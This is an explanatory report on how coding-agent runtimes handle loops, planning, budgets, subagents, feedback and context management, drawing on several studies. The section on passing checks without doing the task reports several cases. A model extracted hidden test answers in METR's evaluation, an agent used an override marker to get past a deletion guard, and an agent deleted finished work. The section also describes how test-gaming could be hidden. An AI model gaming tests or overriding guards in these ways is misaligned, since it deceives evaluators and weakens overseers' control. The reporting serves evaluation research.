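The design comes from ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. As Rombaut describes it, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the result of each action feeds into the next piece of reasoning. In the invoicing task, the model might write that 03/04/2026 is ambiguous and call `parse_date` on it. Once the observation shows 4 March, the model can reason from that date instead of guessing. Many current models do this reasoning privately, but the loop is the same.

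### Where the plan is kept

In a plain ReAct loop, the plan exists only in the text the model writes. The model can change it after any observation, which is useful when a test fails unexpectedly. But the plan lasts only as long as the runtime keeps that text in the history, so compaction can remove it.

A runtime can instead store the plan as an explicit list and give the model a tool for adding items and marking them as done. For the invoicing task, the items might be to reproduce the bug, fix it, check American dates and open the pull request. The runtime puts the current list into every input so that the list survives compaction, and the developer can read it too. However, the model can mark an item as done without doing it, unless the runtime checks.

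Developers can also hard-code the order of work. Agentless, the bug-fixing system mentioned earlier, runs ten separate scripts that pass files to one another. If an early script selects the wrong source file, no later script can send the work back.

Rombaut classified 13 open-source coding agents by what determines the next action. In nine, the model does. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the developer's code sets the sequence of stages, and in Aider the user chooses the files and starts each round of edits. In Prometheus, the model chooses tools within a stage, while code controls the move from one stage to another.

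### Other loop patterns

In plan-then-execute, one model call writes a plan and later calls carry it out. The planning prompt that Thangarajah and colleagues added to Claude Code worked this way. Aider has a mode in which one model writes the plan and a second makes the edits. This can save money if the second model is cheaper, but a plan written before the model has read the failing tests may need revision.

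A generate-test-repair loop checks the model's work automatically. After each edit, Aider can run the tests and a code checker, return any errors to the model and request another attempt, up to a set number of rounds. In a plain ReAct loop, the tests run only if the model calls for them.

Retrying means starting again from the original files with a new history, so that a mistaken assumption from one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, that is 83 percent. Attempts by the same model often share mistakes, so the real figure is usually lower. The runtime also has to identify which attempt succeeded. Agentless generates 20 patches by default and takes a majority vote, while SWE-agent can make several full attempts and have a reviewer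 model choose one.

Tree search branches from intermediate points instead of always starting over. Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It repeatedly selects a promising point in the tree, tries a new action there, scores the result from −100 to 100 and uses that score to update the points that led to it. A common rule for selecting a branch is to pick the one with the highest value of

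*r* + *c*·√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *r* is the branch's average score, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to the point it starts from, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors rarely tried branches. Suppose *c* is 50 and there have been nine visits in total. A branch that averages 40 after eight visits gets 66, and a branch that scored 30 on its only visit gets 104, so the search tries the second branch again.

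Branching also requires restoring the files to their state at the branch point. Moatless Tools keeps file changes in memory and copies them for each branch. DARS-Agent, another tree-search system, resets its sandbox and replays every action from the start, which takes longer the deeper the branch is. Neither method can unsend an e-mail, so tree search suits tasks whose actions are reversible.

Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents combine several of these patterns. The two exceptions, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent, are deliberately simple. Seven agents use a ReAct loop as their main structure, often with another pattern inside or around it. In Moatless Tools, the same code for a single step can run in an ordinary loop or a tree search, depending on a setting. Readers can therefore learn little about how a system works from a label such as "ReAct agent". Rombaut compared source code and didn't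 measure performance, so combined patterns may be common without working better.

### Stopping and getting stuck

If the loop stops at the first response without a tool call, the model decides when the work is finished, and a message such as "I'll run the tests next" could end the task by accident. mini-SWE-agent avoids this by requiring an explicit submission. If it can't parse a response, it adds an error message to the history and continues.

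An agent can also continue for too long. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models keep submitting answers without telling them which were correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models reached good answers and then replaced them with worse ones, but they kept their correct answers on the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

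Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Rombaut cites one study in which they were 12 to 82 percent longer and another in which they used up to four times the resources. In a third, failing agents often repeated the same cycle of actions without adapting.

A simple stuck detector looks for identical tool calls. It will sometimes be wrong, because an agent waiting for a server to start has good reason to repeat a command. McFadyen and colleagues compared answers instead. If a model submitted at least three answers in a row, usually with no other tool use in between, a second model judged whether they all meant the same thing. If they did, the runtime ended the run. The detector Lewis used prompted the agent to change approach, which uses more tokens than ending the run but gives the agent another chance.

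### Saving and resuming

A long task may have to survive a crash or wait overnight for an approval. The runtime can resume by loading the saved history and making the next call, if the files are also in the right state. Codex and OpenCode save their sessions in a database for this purpose. After each tool call, Cline records the state of the project's files in a repository separate from the user's. Agentless saves the output of each stage and can skip stages it has already completed.

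If the program crashes after `execute` has sent an e-mail but before `save` has recorded it, the resumed agent might send the e-mail again. A safer runtime records each call before executing it and, after a crash, checks whether any unfinished call took effect. The runtime also has to allow for changes made while the agent was stopped, such as a colleague's edit to `dates.py`.

### The budget as part of the loop

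The budget determines how much the agent can explore and correct its mistakes. Token budgets usually count the whole input at every step, so they run out faster than their size suggests. In the earlier example with a 10,000-token preamble and 2,000 new tokens per step, a budget of 10 million tokens would last about 95 steps without compaction.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much the budget affects scores. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using the same ReAct-style loop with compaction. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per run.

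The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual published level. The last three columns show how the runs with feedback ended.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain, in points | Solved | Repeated answers | Out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
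| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

HealthBench awards partial credit, and no run earned full marks. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The coding gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software benchmark performance by about 25 percent.

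The study also used existing results from 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's summary, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded nearly all of these as failures, and a reader who saw only the score couldn't have told them apart from tasks the agent was unable to do.

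A fixed token budget is most likely to limit agents on long tasks, because they need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found gains of up to 59 percent on such attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

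Each further gain requires a much larger token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling added 5 points, an increase from 10 million to 80 million tokens would add 15 points, and the next 15 would require 640 million.

One way to choose a budget is to minimize the cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts. Suppose 100 attempts produce one success for $100 with a small budget, ten for $400 with a medium budget, and 14 for $1,000 with a large budget. The cost per success is $100, $40 and about $71, so the medium budget is the most economical. The large budget still produces four more successes, which matters more if the test is meant to show whether an agent could carry out an attack at all.

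Not every failure is due to the budget. In the runs with feedback, the budget ended about 39 percent of the unsuccessful attempts on Terminal-Bench but only 1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the others ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Repeated answers are better evidence of a limit in the agent than an exhausted budget is, although a different prompt or tool might have helped it continue. Anyone interpreting a failure therefore needs to know why the run stopped and whether scores were still rising at that budget.

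Using the same budget for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results are comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. In these tests, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with an 80 percent success rate. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

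### Subagents

When the main model calls for a subagent, the runtime starts a new loop with a fresh history and a description of the job. The subagent works through its own steps and writes a final report, which the runtime returns to the main model as an observation.

The main benefit of a subagent is that it keeps details out of the main agent's context. Suppose the invoicing agent has to check 40 files of 3,000 tokens each for other date bugs. Reading them itself would add 120,000 tokens to its history, while a subagent could read them and return a 500-token report. Several subagents can also work at the same time, and the runtime can give each one only the tools it needs.

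Handing work to a subagent can lose information in both directions. If the main model requests a list of functions that parse dates but doesn't mention the country setting, the subagent may leave that setting out of its report. The main model also can't see the files behind the report, so it may accept a mistake or have to repeat the work. Two subagents that edit the same file can make conflicting changes.

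Five of Rombaut's 13 agents can start subagents explicitly. Codex gives the model tools to start subagents, message them and collect their results, and it limits how deeply subagents can be nested. OpenCode offers specialized roles, such as one for exploring code. That role has no editing tools by default, but it can still change files through its shell unless another rule prevents it. Gemini CLI gives a subagent that has run out of time one last turn to report what it found.

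McFadyen and colleagues measured one part of the trade-off by comparing a single long run with ten independent runs that shared the same total budget. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Ten runs raised the average success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3 to 70.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7 to 72.0 percent on Terminal-Bench. With smaller total budgets, the single run did better on both software benchmarks because each of the ten runs had too few tokens to make progress. The benefit of ten runs tended to be smaller for newer models.

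The comparison shows that separate contexts are of limited use when each part of a task needs a long sequence of dependent steps. Subagents should help more when a job splits into independent parts, such as searching different folders. The comparison doesn't measure how well subagents cooperate, because these runs didn't divide the work or exchange reports.

### How much planning to leave to the model

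The best reason to let the model plan is that developers can't predict everything an agent will discover. In the invoicing task, the American tests failed, and a one-line edit became a change that depended on each customer's country. A fixed sequence could handle this only if its developer had let it return from testing to repair.

This argument becomes stronger as models improve. Guo and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train planning, checking and recovery into the model itself. An extra planning stage may then add less. In Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment, the planning prompt helped less after fine-tuning than before, though the difference may be due to chance. Removing explicit planning from a whole runtime would test this more directly.

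Fixed control flow is better when people need to know in advance what a system will do. The developer can limit the number of model calls, test each stage separately and provide different tools at each stage. AutoCodeRover's search stage, for example, has only search tools, so the model can't edit a file while it is still looking for the bug. Because the model makes fewer choices, an early error also has fewer chances to affect later steps. However, the model can still do poor work within a stage, such as writing a faulty patch.

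A system can use both approaches. A company could let a model choose which records to read to find out why a customer's invoice is wrong. Fixed code would then calculate the refund, get an employee's approval and make the payment, so the model couldn't skip the approval.

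## Feedback: how an agent learns that something went wrong

An agent can correct a mistake only if evidence of it reaches a later model call. This evidence can arrive on three time scales. Within a step, the invoicing agent's editing tool might return an error because the text to be replaced occurs twice. Within the task, the test suite shows that the first fix broke American dates. Across tasks, developers might read the logs of many sessions, notice that the agent often overlooks the American format, and change the runtime, the stored memories or the model.

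### How small errors add up

Suppose each step has a probability *p* of a fatal error, independently of the other steps. The agent then gets through *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1 percent and 100 steps, this probability is 37 percent. If a check after each step catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the probability becomes (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With *c* = 80 percent, the rate of unrepaired errors per step falls to 0.2 percent and the success rate rises to 82 percent.

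A check can also do harm by leading the agent to "repair" correct work. If it ruins a share *f* of the correct steps, the error rate per step becomes *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. With *f* = 1 percent, the success rate drops to 30 percent, lower than with no check. The check in this example helps only if it ruins fewer than about 0.8 percent of correct steps.

In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested agents in a simulated household and found that they often acted as if they held an object they had never picked up, and that this one false belief spoiled many later steps.

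Errors also concentrate in particular tasks. If half of all tasks had no risk of error and the other half had a 2 percent risk per step, the average would still be 1 percent per step, but agents would complete about 57 percent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict the success rate.

Checks can share weaknesses too. Two independent checks that each catch 80 percent of errors would together catch 96 percent and raise the success rate to about 96 percent. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the success rate stays at 82 percent.

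### Error messages and automatic checks within a step

An agent gets its fastest feedback from the tool itself, such as an error message that helps it correct a call. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that adds code checks to this feedback. After each edit to a Python file with the runtime's file tools, it runs a fast check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, and adds the findings to the tool's result.

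If the invoicing agent's edit called a function `get_contry` that doesn't exist, such a checker would report the undefined name before the agent used a step to run the tests. It would not flag code that reads the day first for every customer, because that code is valid Python. Fan and colleagues kept the checker on in all their experiments with file tools, so they didn't measure how much it helps on its own.

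The position of a warning may matter as well as its content. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that revises a runtime automatically. When the runtime added warnings to tool output, the agent still submitted faulty work on the next step in two tasks. The system then moved the warnings to just before the next model call, and the agent passed both tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the system also changed the shell tool in the same round and ran each task just twice.

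### Reflexion: trying again with a written lesson

Reflexion, the method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines retrying with feedback from the previous attempt:

1. An actor, usually a model in a ReAct loop, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a test, a simple rule or another model call.
3. A further model call reads the attempt and the score and writes a short lesson about what to do differently.
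4. The runtime stores the lesson, resets the environment and lets the actor try again with the lesson in its input. It usually keeps only the last one to three lessons.

In the household simulation, the evaluator was a rule that counted an attempt as a failure if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. The agent with Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that restarted without lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials. The 130 includes every task the agent solved on any trial, so it isn't the success rate of a single attempt.

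Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Written lessons raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing the model only its last attempt. But the evaluator checked each answer against the correct answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that still uses the basic design. It receives a score after each action and keeps up to three lessons.

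### Can a model correct itself?

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction without the correct answer as a guide. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the procedure stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

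| Model | Test | First answer | Review, stopping when correct | Review without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (the Wikipedia questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
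| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The version that used correct answers could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without those answers, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5 was more likely to make a correct answer wrong on GSM8K than to fix a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, it often switched to another plausible option when asked to review its answer.

Huang and colleagues also compared methods that use the same number of model responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the mathematics problems for two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0 percent. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. A gain from self-correction may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

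More recent results are better but depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. In one test, SAT, the model must find true or false values that make a logical formula true. These can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. "Spoiled" is the percentage of all questions on which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

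| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | SAT, spoiled | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised | BBEH, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 | 65.0 | 2.1 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 0.4 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 0.4 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 2.9 |

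All five models improved on SAT and almost never replaced a correct solution with a wrong one. But on BBEH, Claude Haiku replaced more than a third of its correct answers with wrong ones and scored slightly lower overall. Stav and colleagues had two models rate how easy each type of BBEH task is to check, and the types rated easier tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65).

The strongest model gained little on BBEH, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly found that added self-correction improved reasoning models little, and that it took a lot of time. Developers can train models to revise their answers better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several such methods, which often use rewards that software can verify.

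The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad for current models. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among the same number of independent answers, so some of the gains may come from just having a second attempt. They also didn't test writing code or using tools.

### What an outside check adds

Let *C* stand for whether an answer is correct, *X* for everything in the model's input, including that answer, and *R* for the review the model writes. The review depends only on *X*, the fixed weights and random sampling. In the notation of information theory,

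*I*(*C*; *R* | *X*) = 0,

which means that the review gives no new information about correctness to someone who already has *X* and can draw every conclusion from it. Running a test is different. The result, *T*, depends on facts that may be missing from *X*, such as the installed version of a library, so *I*(*C*; *T* | *X*) can be greater than zero.

A real model doesn't draw every conclusion from its input on the first pass, so self-review can help with SAT, where the formula contains everything needed to check an answer. Similarly, the invoicing agent could reread its edit and notice that it had swapped two variables. But if it had never opened the two failing tests for American customers, it couldn't learn by rereading that they fail.

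A second model used as a reviewer has different weights, so it may recognize a mistake that the first model tends to make. But if it reads only the same transcript, it is missing the same facts about the files and the customers as the first model. It can check more if it has tools to open the files and run the tests itself.

A person can add information that isn't on the machine. For example, a colleague who reviews the pull request might know that one Canadian customer uses both date formats. Requiring approval before an action also lets a person object, but it is mainly a form of permission.

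### Passing the check without doing the task

A check usually covers only part of the task. If the invoicing agent deleted the two failing tests, the suite would pass, but American customers would still get the wrong dates.

An agent's own checks can also be too weak to catch its mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to recover records from a damaged database log. It recovered only part of the table, guessed the missing values from a pattern, confirmed that the file had 11 rows and stopped. The agent failed because the benchmark's test compared the values themselves.

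Even a good check may run too early. In another task, the agent produced the required image and confirmed it was correct, then deleted it while tidying up. Barbaste and colleagues list "verify-on-stop guards" among the patterns they found in coding runtimes. Such a guard runs a check when the agent tries to finish, so it would have caught the missing image.

Cheating on purpose-built tests is a more serious problem for anyone measuring what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered it in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In some intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol included code to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

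METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, rather than the 80 percent AISI used. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
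|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a different flaw. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

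METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct runtime. METR believes the runtime's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect the rate. If so, the same model could have a different rate in another setup.

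### Improving the runtime from its own logs

Developers usually improve a runtime by reading the logs of failed runs and changing the code. The system that Lin and colleagues built, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), automates this process. It uses three agents, all with the same model, GPT-5.4, and repeats the following round:

1. The first agent attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
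2. From the second round on, the system compares the results with the predictions attached to earlier changes and reverts the changes that didn't work.
3. The second agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded.
4. The third agent uses the reports to edit the runtime. For each edit, it records the evidence, the likely cause of the failure, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
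5. The system saves the new version for the next round.

The starting runtime had only a shell tool. The third agent could change its prompts, tools, skills, subagents, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs before or after a model or tool call). It could not change the benchmark's tests, the logs or the model's settings. Without that restriction, it could have raised the score by disabling a test or increasing the reasoning effort.

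Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the improved runtime scored 75.6 percent, compared with 75.2 for the starting runtime. Barbaste and colleagues give AHE's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.9 percent, but in Lin and colleagues' paper that figure is the score of OpenAI's Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is 13 more successful runs out of 178. The system developed its changes on the same 89 tasks, and 77.0 percent is the best score from any of its rounds, so the measured gain probably overstates the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which the system did not use to develop its changes, the difference is only two tasks out of 500, although the improved runtime used 12 percent fewer tokens.

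The changes also improved the scores of models from three other companies, by 5.1 to 10.1 points. These tests used the same 89 tasks, so the evidence that the changes help other models is stronger than the evidence that they help with other tasks.

Lin and colleagues added one improved component at a time to the starting runtime to find out which changes mattered. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2 and on its 30 hardest tasks.

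| Runtime | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting runtime | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| With the new memory only | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| With all four | 77.0 | 53.3 |

The new memory, a file with 12 lessons from earlier failures, produced the largest single gain. The results for middleware and the system prompt each differ from the starting score by only four runs, which may be chance.

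The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but all the changes together added only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several components made the agent check its work before finishing, so together they used up steps on repeated checks. On the hard tasks, the memory file alone did better than the full set of components. The system prompt may have done badly because some of its rules relied on the other components.

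The deleted image led to a change in the runtime. The prompt already advised the agent not to destroy finished work, but the agent did so anyway. The third agent then added a guard to the shell tool that recorded which files a successful check had used and blocked commands that would delete them. The image task had failed in both runs before this change and passed in both afterward. The agent could still override the guard with a marker, and in a web-server task it used the marker to delete a working page. A later round then removed the override.

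The third agent correctly predicted 51.4 percent of the tasks its edits would fix, about five times as many as random guessing would have, but only 11.1 percent of the tasks that would go from passing to failing. Rerunning the whole benchmark after each round was essential because the agent's explanation of an edit rarely identified the tasks it would break.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating one more level. One agent works on a task, a second evaluates it and a third improves the runtime, while an outer loop improves the instructions of all three. The paper reports no experiments. The outer loop can also change the evaluator's instructions and the scoring function, even though the resulting score is the measure of its success. Without a separate, fixed test, it could appear to make progress by making the evaluator more lenient.

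Developers can use the same logs to train the model, for example by rewarding runs that pass their tests. This can make a flaw in a test more harmful, because training would also reward any run that passed by cheating.

Punishing a model for cheating that developers detect may teach it to hide the cheating. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's private reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions there.

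## What single components add: experiments that switch one off

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system, keep the rest the same and rerun the tasks. The change in the score estimates what that part contributed. Fan and colleagues, who built the runtime with automatic code checks described earlier, used ablations to test planning, context management and the action space (the tools the model can call).

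Every run used the same ReAct loop, with at most 300 steps per task. The models were three sizes of Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion weights, and Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model ran with five context strategies, each in windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each model also ran once without planning and once with only a shell, both times with the largest window and the most elaborate strategy. That makes 22 settings for each model on each benchmark, or 176 in total.

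### Five ways to manage the context

| Strategy | What happens as the history grows |
|---|---|
| None | The run ends with an error when the window overflows |
| Elision | Short markers replace old tool results |
| Elision with recall | The same, but the runtime stores the originals and the model can request them |
| Summaries | A model-written summary replaces old messages |
| Staged | Elision with recall comes first, and summaries follow only if the history is still too long |

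With a usable window of 100,000 tokens, the staged strategy works like this after each step:

1. The runtime adds the newest response and observation to the history. If the model requested a stored result, the runtime copies it back in.
2. It protects the system prompt, the task and the most recent steps from any change. The recent part can take up to 30,000 tokens and always includes at least two steps.
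3. If the history has reached 60,000 tokens, the runtime stores the bulky tool results from the unprotected middle and leaves markers in their place.
4. If the history still has at least 85,000 tokens, a separate call to the same model summarizes the oldest events in the middle.

The lower threshold triggers elision because it needs no model call. The three simpler strategies act only at the higher threshold.

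The table compares no management with the staged strategy on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | None, 32,000 tokens | Staged, 32,000 tokens | None, 128,000 tokens | Staged, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4%, $0.04 | 21.2%, $0.11 | 24.8%, $0.09 | 25.2%, $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4%, $0.05 | 42.2%, $0.17 | 40.2%, $0.25 | 44.0%, $0.34 |
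| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4%, $0.26 | 55.6%, $1.45 | 59.8%, $2.08 | 65.8%, $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6%, $0.87 | 63.8%, $2.04 | 67.4%, $3.27 | 68.6%, $3.14 |

Context management added 35.7 points in the smallest window, averaged over the models and the four managed strategies, and the gain fell to 15.9, 5.5 and 2.7 points as the window grew. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 7.5, 4.8 and 2.8. Lewis also found a large gain in a small window and none in a large one.

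Most of the benefit came from preventing overflow. Without management, 78.7 percent of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7 percent overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step, and its labels matched human ones about 94 percent of the time. In the smallest window, the typical unmanaged run ended after 20 to 30 steps, usually while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. Managed runs typically lasted 50 to 180 steps and reached the testing stage. At comparable points in a run, managed and unmanaged agents divided their time similarly between searching, editing and testing.

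A small context window can also distort comparisons between models. The largest Nemotron model came last with 32,000 tokens and no context management, but it beat the smallest one by 34 points with the staged strategy.

The managed strategies had similar success rates, and the staged one was the cheapest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Averaged over the four windows, it cost 5 to 14 percent less than summaries alone. These costs use flat prices for input and output tokens, with no separate price for cached text, so prompt caching could change the ranking.

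### Why the agents rarely used stored results

Making elision reversible had no measurable benefit. In 32 comparisons, elision with recall did better than plain elision 15 times, worse 14 times and the same three times. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, the models never used it. The smallest Nemotron model used it most, about 4.3 times per Terminal-Bench task in the smallest window, and solved three fewer tasks than with plain elision.

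Coding agents may have little need for such a store because they can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, as recommended in the recall tool's description.

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, suggest another reason: a model can't reliably tell how much space each part of its context takes up. Their runtime has a dashboard listing the size, age and status of each block of context. On 75 long workflow tasks, such as sorting an inbox, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 with the dashboard and 28 without it, using the same storage tools both times. With the dashboard, it archived blocks 69 times and retrieved them 105 times, compared with 255 and 57 without it. It still solved 34 tasks with the dashboard but no recovery, so recovery itself may add only a little even here.

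### Planning

The next table covers the planning and tool experiments, all with the staged strategy and 128,000 tokens.

| Benchmark and model | Planning and all tools | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| SWE-bench, Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
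| SWE-bench, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5%, $0.14 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1%, $0.28 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9%, $2.43 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

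When planning is on, the runtime keeps an explicit task list, as described earlier, and the system prompt requires one for any job of about three or more steps. Turning planning off removes both the list and the instructions, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

Planning nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest model on SWE-bench. Without it, the typical run lasted only five steps, and 68.6 percent of runs ended before the agent edited anything. With planning, the typical run lasted 40 steps, and the share that ended without an edit fell to 27.8 percent. The longer runs also cost more.

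Planning cut the cost of running the two strongest models on SWE-bench by about 30 percent. The largest Nemotron model's typical run fell from 108 steps to 74, mainly because the agent spent less time rechecking its work after the edit. Both models' success rates fell slightly, but the drops could easily be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues conclude that planning helps weaker models finish tasks and makes stronger models cheaper to run. However, the claim about weaker models rests on a single model. Nemotron-3 120B solved no more tasks with planning on either benchmark, and planning raised its cost on one and lowered it on the other.

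### Typed tools or only a shell

The full toolset has a shell and seven typed tools for working with files and fetching web pages. When only the shell remained, the smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which suggests a habit from training. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its runs ended after such a call.

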